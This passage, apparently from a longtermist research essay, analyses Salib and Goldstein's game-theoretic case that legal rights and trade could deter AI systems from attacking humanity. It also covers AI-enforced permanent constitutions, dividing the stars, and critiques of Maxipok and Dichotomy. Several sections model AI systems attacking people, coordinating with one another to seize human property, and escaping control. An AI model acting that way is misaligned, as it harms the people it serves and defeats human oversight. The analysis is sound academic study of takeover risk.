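| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
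| **AI holds back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI side gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if both held back.

Only the order of the numbers matters, and it reflects four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources, attacks destroy some of what the sides are fighting over, striking is better than being struck, and war is most destructive when both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein admit that other assumptions would produce a different game. For instance, if holding back were the best reply to a peaceful opponent, trust alone could prevent the war.

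They also assume that the AI side has what they call moderate power. People can reliably control a low-power system, so it gains nothing by attacking. A high-power system can defeat humanity with almost no losses or risk, and no legal right would give it a reason not to attack. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping control or winning, but could also lose. This category is wide and may include systems much more capable than people.

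Threatening such a system with punishment does little good if it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted is more promising, but Salib and Goldstein consider it fragile. Suppose humans force AI systems to work for them but treat them a little better, so that the payoffs are 1,500 for AI and 3,500 for humans instead of 0 and 5,000. The AI systems then prefer obedience to a war worth 1,000 to them, and humans prefer this arrangement to holding back, which would give them 3,000. But if exploiting AI were worth only 3,999 to humans to begin with, no division would work, because they would have to give up more than 1,000 to prevent a revolt and would be left with less than 3,000.

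People might also withdraw the right later, since they give something up by granting it. They would be especially tempted to act early if they expected AI to become stronger, much as some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing power.

### How trade can make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems rights that would benefit both them and humans. AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them or their possessions, as corporations can. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. Humans and AI systems couldn't rely on a contract not to fight, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small exchanges, and the expectation of more exchanges gives each side a reason not to attack.

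In the expanded game, both sides can trade instead of holding back. Each round of trade is worth 3 to each side, and trade continues until somebody attacks.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | 3, 3 in every round |

After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack. If both expect to trade for at least that long, neither wants to attack a peaceful partner.

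Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and write that including it would generally just require more rounds. This is true only if the discount is small. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each round that trade will end for good. It then lasts 1,000 rounds on average and is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better. In general, trade keeps the peace if

**g / P > r**

where g is a side's yearly gain from trade, P is what it could expect to gain by attacking, and r is the yearly rate at which it discounts the future, including the risk that trade ends. With g at 50 and P at 1,000, the ratio is 5%, and peace pays if r is 3%. It stops paying if g falls below 30.

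Trade also doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both sides attack because each expects the other to. The more trade is worth, the less each side needs to trust the other. In the table above, if trade would be worth 5,100 in total, a side should choose it only if it is at least 91% sure that the other will too. If trade would be worth 30,000, being 4% sure is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights would help here even if they changed no payoffs, because both sides could base their expectations on a law that protects AI contracts. Language models may need such help, since in experiments that Hadfield and Koh cite, they cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but had trouble in a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

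Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But people on both sides of these conflicts continued to need one another's goods and labour, which may not be true of AI systems and humans.

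### What people would have to sell

AI systems could buy land and machines from people, but these sales would eventually end, so trade can protect people in the long run only if AI systems keep paying for human work. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if they were better than people at every job, because of comparative advantage. Their example is a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays Betty $300 to do them, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

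An AI system can copy itself, so it may not run short of time as a person does. But it could run short of computer chips, and people don't need advanced chips to live. It might then hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. If it were short of energy instead, this reason to hire people would fail, because people also need energy. Suppose a robot uses 5 units of energy to do a job, while a person needs 20 units to live long enough to do it. The system would save energy by using the robot, and would also gain by taking the energy that keeps people alive.

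Salib and Goldstein suggest that more powerful AI might remove such conflicts, for instance by making fusion power work. They also argue that a more capable system has more valuable uses for its time, so it may gain more by leaving other work to people. That makes trade more valuable in total, but not necessarily relative to what the system could take. In Restrepo's model, a person's work is worth no more than the computing power that could replace it. If people owned valuable land and machines but their work was worth very little, P would be large and g small.

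### Owners that outgrow their partners

Property rights could also help create the threat they are meant to reduce. An AI system could spend its earnings on computing power, political influence or weapons. If AI owners save more or earn higher returns than people, their share of wealth grows as Ada's did, and a moderate-power system may become a high-power one. It would then attack with little fear of losing, whereas people might have won an earlier war. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger in this case.

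They answer that their model predicts an early war without rights anyway, so at worst granting rights would only delay it. This answer depends on the payoffs in the first table. If people could keep control for another twenty years without granting rights and use that time to make AI safer, giving AI systems their own wealth could be a serious mistake.

To prevent AI from becoming too powerful, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AI systems' rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. The systems would have to record how they use their computing power, and might have to give regulators copies of themselves. A system that broke these rules could lose its money or its right to trade, which would be a penalty only if it had something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the rights to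 reproduce, improve themselves and keep their activities private.

People could also make an attack more harmful to the AI systems that launch it. In an emergency, for example, they might destroy the factories that make advanced chips. This would hurt AI more than people, who can do most ordinary computing on simpler hardware.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late, and they expect people to withdraw them if AI systems attempted a takeover. But AI systems have less reason to trust the arrangement if people can easily withdraw the rights, and making the rights irrevocable could make an early mistake permanent.

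### Would AI owners respect human property?

If AIs that own property became far richer than people, human property would need a different kind of protection. Many of these AIs would rely on the law to protect them from one another, which might make them reluctant to break it against people. Hanson's comparison with retired people suggests something similar, since young people depend on the same property law that protects pensions. Matthew Barnett also favours this general approach to keeping the peace. When he shared an early version of Salib and Goldstein's paper, he wrote that it matched many of his own thoughts about AI governance (Barnett, 2024).

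Suppose ten AI owners each hold 9% of the world's wealth, and people hold the other 10%. If the AI owners seized and divided the human share, each would hold 10%. But the seizure would show that a majority can take what a minority owns, and each AI owner might be in the next minority. If this created more than a 10% risk of losing everything, the seizure would not be worthwhile. If people held only 1%, each AI owner would gain a tenth of a percentage point, and any risk above 1% would outweigh the gain. Under a shared legal order, a small human share may therefore be safer than a large one, because AI owners would gain less by taking it.

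The argument holds only if AI owners believe that robbing people would endanger the AIs' own property. They might instead distinguish between AI and human owners, as past societies have distinguished between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of Portugal, where the Inquisition took the property of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign traders could not recover their loans to imprisoned merchants and became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The seizures damaged the whole country's trade, but the Inquisition kept the money and continued seizing property.

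AI systems that own property would also have to coordinate to carry out a seizure. A post on the RNWY blog points out that if no single system can take over alone, a revolt is a gamble on what the others will do. But AI agents may be better at coordinating than people. The pricing experiments suggest that they can sometimes settle on a shared policy without an explicit agreement. Hadfield and Koh also describe agents that can read one another's source code, which in theory lets them cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Because people have no source code to show, AI systems might find it easier to make binding promises to one another than to people.

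This protection also disappears if there is only one AI owner, because that owner would face no rivals. Salib and Goldstein treat AI as a single player partly because they think the first human-level system may be the only one that matters, even if it runs as millions of copies.

### Shares by degree, war at a threshold

While peace lasts, legal rights and relative power can change each side's share by any amount. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

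If the AI side's chance of winning a war that destroys 20% rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from the war and people can expect 8%. A peaceful settlement could then leave people with anything from 8% to 28%, and laws on contracts, taxes and inheritance could help determine where in this range they end up. If the AI side were certain to win, people could keep at most the 20% that a war would destroy. If it could also win without destroying anything, threatening to fight would not let people keep anything, and they would have to rely on trade, the shared legal order or the AI side's good will.

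The outbreak of war, by contrast, has a threshold. In the earlier example, with P at 1,000 and r at 3%, attacking becomes more profitable than trading when the yearly gain from trade falls below 30. Halving what an attacker could expect to gain would lower the threshold to 15. Better rights, duties and defences may therefore have no visible effect for decades and then determine whether war breaks out.

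If human work is certain to become worthless, however, and nothing else deters an attack, the threshold only moves to a later date. Both sides may then see the war coming and try to strike first, so the peace could end long before trade stops benefiting them. Salib and Goldstein say their cooperative outcome requires a game with no known last round. They hope that humans and AI will both become so powerful that war is too destructive to consider, as it is between nuclear powers. In that case, the share of wealth that people held when the danger passed could matter for a very long time.

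## Dividing space and fixing institutions: can early differences last?

Few divisions of wealth or power have lasted more than a few centuries. In 2013 a reader of Beckstead's critique argued that almost nothing we do short of causing extinction will last either. Any change to the English language, the American political system, the New York subway or Islam would be moot in five thousand years, just as changes to Old Kingdom Egypt are moot now. The reader reasoned that future people will know far more than we do and can fix whatever they dislike, but can't undo extinction. The reader allowed one exception, a change that enforces itself, such as a tyrannical constitution backed by unbeatable nanotechnology, but thought this would already count as an existential catastrophe.

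This is the washing-out objection. If it is right, the distribution of wealth and power among the first owners of advanced AI makes no predictable difference to the long-run future.

### Three flaws that might survive

Beckstead conceded much of this, including that the details of most standards will probably disappear, but he tentatively suggested that three kinds of flaw might survive.

One way early differences could last is through a bad distribution of resources. A market might divide the resources of a young post-human civilisation according to wealth. If the people who would use them well are poor at the time, fewer resources will ever go to good uses.

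Another is a constitution that is too hard to amend. Suppose an amendment needs two thirds of the vote and the present rules unfairly favour 40% of voters. Then the other 60% can never change the rules legally, however well they understand the problem.

The last is a standard that costs too much to replace, which may be why the United States still uses non-metric units. Hanson speculated that base ten, English or even the Windows operating system might last for trillions of years, which the reader found absurd. Beckstead thought a bad standard could waste only an extremely small fraction of the future's value, and arithmetic supports this. If a switch costs 100 once and saves 1 a year, a patient civilisation that expects to last a million years will make it. It will keep a bad standard only if switching would save less than 100 in total, so it never loses more than the cost of switching.

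The other two flaws are more serious because some people benefit from them and so have a reason to defend them. But revolutionaries can confiscate property and abolish constitutions, and Beckstead did not explain what would prevent this for millions of years.

### How quickly influence fades

The philosopher Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, expressed the objection as a formula. He supposes that an action raises by p the probability that the world will be in some good state 1,000 years from now, which he treats as the start of the far future. The difference lasts until an "exogenous nullifying event", after which it no longer matters which state the world started in. If the good state is a fair constitution, a coup that would overthrow it and a reform movement that would have introduced it anyway are both such events.

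If these events happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt). Let v(t) be the extra value per year of being in the good state at time t. The expected value of the action in the far future is then:

**p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt**

If civilisation stays on Earth and v is constant, this comes to about p × v/r. If r is 0.1% a year, the difference lasts 1,000 years on average, even if civilisation lasts a billion years.

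If civilisation instead spreads through space at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. Without Tarsney's adjustments for the start of settlement and the uneven density of stars, v(t) is ct³ for some constant c, and the total is p × 6c/r⁴. Halving r then makes the action 16 times as valuable, compared with twice as valuable if civilisation stays on Earth. The total is still finite because exponential decay eventually outpaces cubic growth.

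Tarsney concludes that the case for trying to influence the far future looks robust if one simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. For example, suppose r is almost certainly 1% a year, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one in a million a year. On Earth, the likely rate gives an expected duration of 100 years, and the unlikely one adds another 100. Half the value of the action therefore comes from a possibility that is almost certainly false, and with cubic growth, practically all of it does.

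Tarsney's example is preventing extinction, so the objection applies to that cause too. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. It also estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would settle our region of space if we did not. If these replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it seems.

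The objection also undermines the case for preventing an AI takeover, because the AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks that civilisation would be worse is predicting how events this century will affect the quality of the distant future, which nobody can do if the objection is right. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that a consistent sceptic would only try to keep some civilisation of human origin alive, which is a narrower aim than Maxipok.

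However, an effect could last forever and still add nothing to expected value if nobody can tell in advance whether it will be good or bad. Tarsney cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts falls towards chance about five years ahead. Tarsney credits Trammell with a possible exception, which is that the founders of family fortunes may predict fairly well how their investments will affect heirs many generations later.

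### Customs that lasted for thousands of years

Before the Industrial Revolution, most people in nearly all economies lived close to subsistence. Suppose a valley grows enough grain for 100 people, and a new plough raises the harvest by half. Everyone eats better for a while, so more children survive, until 150 people live as poorly as 100 did before. Population growth erases the gain in income, but it need not change whom people marry, what they drink or how they treat newborn children.

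Caste in India is the most striking example. The geneticist David Reich found that sub-castes living side by side in one village typically differ genetically two to three times as much as northern and southern Europeans do. To stay this distinct, some groups must have married outsiders less than 1% of the time for thousands of years. Caste wastes talent because it assigns work by birth, yet neither economic nor military competition removed it.

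The Islamic ban on alcohol has lasted about 1,400 years, and people in mostly Muslim countries still drink far less than people elsewhere. Where the ban applies depends partly on battles that could have gone the other way, such as the Frankish victory at Tours in 732. Such a ban can also have a lasting effect on population size where people live at subsistence, because grain feeds fewer people when it is made into beer than when it is eaten.

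In Japan, by contrast, many villages had accepted infanticide but gave it up within about a century once the authorities worked against it. The historian Fabian Drixler estimates that infanticide ended perhaps a third of lives in eastern Japan in the eighteenth century, although one reviewer attributed the missing births to abortion. Local governments then paid poor families to raise their children and made most women report their pregnancies. By 1850 a typical couple was raising four or five children.

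These cases count against the view that competition erases everything except extinction, but they are weaker evidence that the outcomes could easily have been different. Ancient Persia, Greece and Rome had milder class systems that did not last, so caste was not inevitable everywhere, but conditions in India may have made it hard to avoid there. We also tend to notice the customs that survived and forget the thousands that disappeared. Even 3,000 years is only 0.3% of a million years, so early differences would need stronger protection than custom has ever provided to last as long as civilisation does.

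### Laws enforced by AI

Forethought argues that technology could provide this protection. Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, can't choose their successors' values and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. New inventions and foreign enemies have also upset their plans. Each of these causes of change could end, so society could settle into a lasting state even though its path there is unpredictable.

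The most detailed proposal for how this could happen comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can. Forethought describes how a dominant power could use it to make a constitution permanent:

1. Developers build an AGI that understands the constitution and has its enforcement as a goal.
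2. The government puts this AGI in charge, or makes all police and military AI obey the constitution and consult the AGI about disputed cases.
3. Engineers store copies of the AGI in many places.
4. As the working systems learn and change, officials reload the original AGI to check that those systems still have the same goals.

It would be as if the US Supreme Court could summon James Madison and ask him what he meant.

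Copying can make the AGI extremely durable. Suppose engineers keep five copies at separate sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction every year, and replace any that are lost. If the risks are independent, all five will be destroyed in the same year only about once in ten billion years. But if the developers gave the original a slightly wrong goal, or if it misreads a clause in a situation nobody foresaw, every copy will make the same error. The proposal therefore only works if developers can align AI very well, and it would preserve a bad constitution just as well as a good one.

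Values could also last without a written constitution. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design AI citizens who sincerely agree with them and need no monitoring. Religious zealots might alter their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their faith. Even a well-meaning society could make its present morality permanent by designing the next generation to share it. Forethought thinks this might end moral progress, if progress has depended on young people who see things differently.

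One reader of Forethought's argument drew the opposite conclusion, writing that redesigning minds is like speeding up evolution, so people who fix their values forever will lose to people who can still change. This objection is strong if the two groups compete, and it resembles Bostrom's worry about competition among uploaded minds. It doesn't apply to a singleton, because a singleton has no competitors.

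Rivals might also agree on a permanent law. Forethought describes a treaty between two countries that requires all police and military AI on both sides to be built to uphold it. Each country would have to inspect the other's systems, which would require much better methods for identifying an AI's goals from its internal workings. Both might sign to avoid an arms race or a war. They would only have to agree on how to divide territory or resources, even if they disagreed about what is good.

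Permanent law therefore doesn't require one power to defeat the others first. But if the treaty's AI controlled both armies and nobody could defy it, it would be close to a singleton by Bostrom's definition. If the countries kept forces outside its control, the world would remain multipolar, but either country could one day break the treaty, perhaps using only a hidden robot factory.

Leaders also don't need permanent control at the start. Forethought imagines leaders who can secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, which it calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether they keep power forever depends on how their risk of losing it changes from one period to the next. If the risk is 10% in every period, however long, they have only a 35% chance of keeping power through the first ten periods, which cover 10,230 years, and they will almost certainly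 lose it eventually. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have an 81% chance of never losing power.

This is also the best answer to the comparison with ancient Egypt. An institution that exists today may disappear long before five thousand years are up and still influence who controls the first AGI and what that AGI enforces. Forethought suggests that the framers of the US Constitution might have had such an effect, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds their liberal ideas into permanent institutions. The pharaohs had no comparable opportunity. Forethought guesses, as a personal judgement and without a model, that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

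### Stars that are hard to conquer

Several powers could also last without a treaty if none could conquer the others. Military theorists call a situation defence-dominant when holding territory is much easier than taking it. Forethought admits that defence-dominant periods have always been temporary. Castles and trenches each favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome these defences.

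*Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons why star systems might be defensible. They are light-years apart, and attackers would find it hard to aim at a particular place from that distance. Defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust. If a ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light hits a one-milligram grain, the collision releases as much energy as about 28 tonnes of TNT. Defenders could also threaten to destroy their own resources, which would deter an attacker who wanted those resources, but not one who only wanted to eliminate a rival.

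These considerations are plausible, but nobody has tested them. Forethought's argument also requires defence to keep its advantage until technology reaches its limit, after which no new weapon could change the balance between attack and defence. Technology may equally reach its limit at a point that favours attack.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose attackers need more than k times the defender's resources to win, and everyone else may join forces against one owner. An owner is then safe with a share of at least:

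**1 / (1 + k)**

If k is 10, an owner with at least 9.1% of all resources is safe, and if k is 99, 1% is enough. If the sides are evenly matched, with k at 1, an owner needs at least half of all resources to be safe. If k is 0.5, even an owner with 60% can lose everything. Distance gives small owners extra safety, because enemies scattered over thousands of light-years can hardly attack together.

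When defence is strong enough, the first division of the stars could last as long as the stars do. Owners might still trade stars or give some away, but the final division would depend heavily on the first. Under a rule of finders keepers, the stars would go to whoever was most powerful when settlement began. An auction would give them to whoever was richest at the time, so its date would matter. In the earlier example of two owners who save at different rates, Ada could buy 71% of the stars at an auction held after 50 years and 97.5% at one held after 200. Officials could also divide the stars by some principle, but the division would last just as long if that principle were mistaken.

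This could happen soon after AI begins to transform industry. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival. Resources within the solar system could also be decisive. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company that seized them might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and outgrow everyone else without using military force.

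A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubted that anyone could do this quickly and secretly with anything like today's industry. The commenter said that people now working on space mining and power transmission are as far from a machine that could dominate the asteroid belt within a year as a medieval blacksmith is from a gigafactory. This is a good reason to expect a delay if progress continues at its present pace, but a weaker one if AI speeds up engineering as much as Forethought expects. A delay also would not make the eventual division less permanent.

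### What a share of the stars is worth

A permanent division matters morally if owners use their resources very differently. Suppose the people who own 30% of all resources use them in the best possible way, and everyone else produces almost nothing of value. If value is proportional to the resources used to produce it, the future reaches about 30% of its potential. MacAskill and Assadi note that this share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 100%, depending on how much the first group owns. The same applies within a group, since each person may spend part of her wealth on herself, part on what is really good and part on a mistaken ideal.

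Small changes in ownership would then have lasting effects. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising the first group's share from 30% to 31% adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, of the best future's value. Preventing catastrophe would have to raise the chance of survival by about 2.7 percentage points to add as much, because the future it saves is worth only 0.30 of the best one. Such differences of degree conflict with Dichotomy.

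Trade could raise the total above 30%. Forethought's *Better Futures* describes a case in which most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible in the universe. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Groups that share a territory might also compromise, for example by creating beings who are both blissful and wise, which would satisfy people who value only one of these qualities. But such bargains are much harder if each group wants as many resources as possible for its own very particular purpose.

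Bargaining can also make things worse. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless a group that does care hands over some of its stars. Suppose someone uses 1% of all resources to carry out such threats. If suffering counts as much as happiness, this lowers the value of the future by at most 2 percentage points. If suffering counts 100 times as much, the suffering produced with that 1% outweighs all the good the other 99% could do. Secure borders would not prevent this, because the group making the threat can carry it out in its own territory.

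### Racing to the frontier

Borders have to be set before anyone can defend them, and setting them by finders keepers might not preserve an early lead. Suppose one group launches its ships a year before another, but its ships travel at 80% of the speed of light and the second group's travel at 90%. The second group catches up after 7.2 light-years, so the first gets a few of the nearest stars and the second gets everything beyond them. The outcome depends almost entirely on a modest difference in speed rather than on the groups' original shares of wealth.

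Going faster also takes much more energy. A ship at 99% of the speed of light has about 4.7 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as one at 90%. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson studied how such a race could shape the colonists. Those who use what they find to launch more and faster ships reach new places first, so they eventually dominate the frontier, whatever the people who sent them wanted. If they use up most of each system before moving on, they may leave little behind the frontier to defend.

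The groups would avoid this waste if they agreed on a division before launching, and each ship could carry a copy of the AGI that enforces the agreement. These copies would also help with another worry about Forethought's argument, that distant colonies would drift apart because messages between them take so long. Each copy could apply the law without waiting for instructions, although nobody at home could correct it in time if it went wrong.

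MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying the decision instead, through a temporary ban on settling space and international laws that lapse unless governments renew them. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is a small precedent. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped to bring in other countries, and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Violations of a ban on interstellar launches would be harder to undo than violations of a satellite treaty. If someone secretly launched a probe at 99% of the speed of light and nobody noticed for a year, even a beam of light sent after it would take 99 years to catch up.

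## Do surviving futures differ by degree or fall into two groups?

Even a permanent division of the stars would hardly matter if every way of dividing them led to equally good results. Dichotomy implies something close to this, since it is the view that the values of nearly all futures cluster either near zero or around one very high value, whatever anybody does.

### From two clusters to a rule

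Dichotomy does not support Maxipok on its own, so MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions they consider fairly innocuous: people can meaningfully change the probability of ending up in the low cluster, and differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between clusters.

Suppose bad futures are worth between 0 and 1 and good ones between 98 and 100. Improving a good future adds at most 2 points, while shifting five percentage points of probability from bad futures to good ones adds nearly 5. But if no available project can reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, reducing that risk adds at most about 0.1 points, and improving the good future may be better. Maxipok therefore requires good futures to be closer together in value when catastrophe is harder to prevent.

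If both assumptions hold, nearly all the value of any action that is close to the best overall must come from making catastrophe less likely. For example, any action with 90% of the greatest possible total impact might have at least 88% of the greatest possible impact on existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi examine three reasons to believe Dichotomy and find them all inadequate.

### Would decent societies converge on the best one?

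Bostrom's reason was that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, where a planet either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Similarly, a society good enough to achieve 1% of possible value might go on to achieve 90%, while worse societies drift towards zero.

In a more extreme version, nearly every surviving society ends up in the same place, which need not be good. If cultural evolution pushed every civilisation towards the same mediocre arrangement, survival would still be the only thing worth influencing. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that societies will converge this way, because future people will probably understand such pressures and could coordinate to resist them. However, Critch's production web illustrates how people might understand a competitive race and still fail to stop it.

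An immortal dictator would face no such pressure. He might discover what is morally best and not care. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, he might avoid learning what is best so that his aims don't change.

A more promising argument concerns what very rich people do with their money. Suppose a person's preferences have the form:

**U = f(x) + g(y)**

Here x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral goals. Each extra dollar she spends on herself adds less than the one before, so f flattens out. But saving a second life is worth as much as saving the first, so g is roughly a straight line. However weak her moral preference is, she eventually becomes rich enough that the next dollar raises g more than f.

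Suppose a person's utility is U = 10 ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is her spending on herself and y is her spending on moral goals, both in thousands of dollars. She spends her first $10 million on herself and everything beyond that on moral goals, so with a fortune of $10 billion, 99.9% goes to moral goals. If she cared about moral goals a hundred times less, she would spend the first $1 billion on herself, which is still very little for somebody who owns a star system. Only people with essentially no moral preference would spend most of a fortune that large on themselves.

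This is a good argument that most of the universe's resources will go to goals that are hard to satiate, but those goals may not be moral. Somebody might want to live as long as possible, or collect galaxies as a hobby. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, and although one person's wish for this fades once she gets there, the competition between them has no limit. People who do spend on moral goals may also be mistaken about morality, and MacAskill and Assadi imagine them building endless temples to a favourite god.

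Billionaires' current giving offers little support for the argument. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion. At a 5% return they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer, but they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. This is weak evidence, partly because it excludes any money they will leave to charity when they die.

People with very different outlooks agree on a lot, such as the value of health, wealth and freedom. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end when technology lets people pursue their final aims directly. Today a doctor can serve both someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want. With advanced technology, the first might create beings that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any desires, and the second would consider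 this nearly worthless. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk in which people who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but not after 100 miles.

Past moral progress is also a doubtful guide to the future, because some of it happened when mistreated groups organised, protested and went on strike to bring it about. Chickens can't do this, and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

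People could end up with different goals whether or not morality is objective. If some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learn them have no desire to act on them. If there are no such truths, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to arrive at the same view. Even two people who came to believe in maximising pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

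One reader of *Against Maxipok* defended convergence by distinguishing two kinds of moral motivation. Some people want to help chickens and others want to help cows, and sharing information won't make them agree. But people who want to do whatever is best, whatever that turns out to be, should treat one another's opinions as evidence. If they pool what they know, they should end up with similar moral beliefs, right or wrong, and create similar futures. This could work for people with the second kind of motivation, but the theorems behind it assume that people start from the same prior beliefs, and moral disagreement may come from different priors. Forethought also thinks that few people today care much about discovering what is best and acting on it.

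### Is there a ceiling on value?

Dichotomy could also hold if goodness has an upper limit that almost any decent surviving society would approach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "Common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy, free people, with little suffering among animals or machines and no war. Most people would probably say such a world achieves a large part of the good that any future could.

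Gambles make this intuition easier to see. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written online debate, MacAskill compared a guaranteed utopia of a similar kind with a gamble that has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. If value rises in proportion to size, the gamble has twice the expected value of the guaranteed utopia. He found taking the gamble problematic, but added that theories on which extra size matters less and less also have serious problems.

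For this defence to work, the ceiling must lie within a fairly narrow range. Suppose the value of a future with total wellbeing W is:

**V = 1 − e^(−W/c)**

V never exceeds 1, and c determines how quickly it approaches that limit. In the invented figures below, all of history so far has a wellbeing of 1, a utopia around one star has 1,000, and a happy civilisation across the galaxy has a trillion.

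| c | History so far | Utopia around one star | Civilisation across the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 100% |

Only the middle value of c fits the defence, which requires that little has been achieved so far and that any happy future would achieve nearly everything. If c is 0.2, history has already achieved nearly everything, so little is at stake in humanity's survival. At a million, even a wonderful society achieves almost nothing if it never leaves its own star.

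It also matters whether the ceiling applies to the whole universe or only to the difference humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so in practice twice as much happiness would again be about twice as good. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, one may have to choose an option that gives the universe a worse chance of reaching every level of goodness.

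Bad futures are a bigger problem, because there seems to be no limit to how bad things can get. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. A new technology would either end civilisation painlessly before then or create ten times as many of these beings. If ten times as many is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of creating them is below 10%. That seems about right, and the same reasoning applies however many beings the first future contains.

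If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, the value of bad futures can range from slightly below zero to astronomically negative. Bad futures then no longer form a cluster, and the best action might be to make a terrible future somewhat less terrible. Survival may even be bad in expectation. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If a utopia around one star is already close to the upper limit, a future that used all of them to produce suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Anyone who puts the chance of such a future above 1 in 10²² should then prefer extinction, which is the opposite of what Maxipok implies.

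A reader objected that beings who would rather be dead could end their lives, so enormous numbers of miserable lives are unlikely unless somebody creates them to carry out a threat. The objection is fair for free people, but a digital mind owned by someone else may not be able to switch itself off. We would also have to be nearly certain that the objection is right to put the chance of such a future below 1 in 10²².

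Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) show in *No Easy Eutopia* that even if value has a ceiling, a great future is easy to reach only if one combines good and bad in a particular way. One method applies one curve to the total good and another to the total bad, then subtracts the second result from the first. If one utopian star system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, one star system of equally intense suffering is enough to get halfway to the floor. A civilisation that filled all but one of the 10²² star systems with happiness, and the last with such suffering, would then lose half its value.

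The other method subtracts the bad from the good, then applies the curve to the result. Small amounts of suffering then only slightly lower the value of a large, happy civilisation. But a million galaxies of suffering cancel out a million galaxies of equal happiness, leaving a future no better than extinction, and adding a single utopian star system makes that future excellent. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this method makes great futures fairly easy to reach, but find the method hard to believe.

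### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could still be true without convergence or a ceiling. Suppose one use of matter and energy produces far more value than nearly all others, such as a kind of computer that generates intense happiness very efficiently. MacAskill and Assadi call the product of this use "valorium". Making valorium would give a civilisation an enormously good future, and making almost anything else would give it a negligible fraction of that value, however pleasant its members found it.

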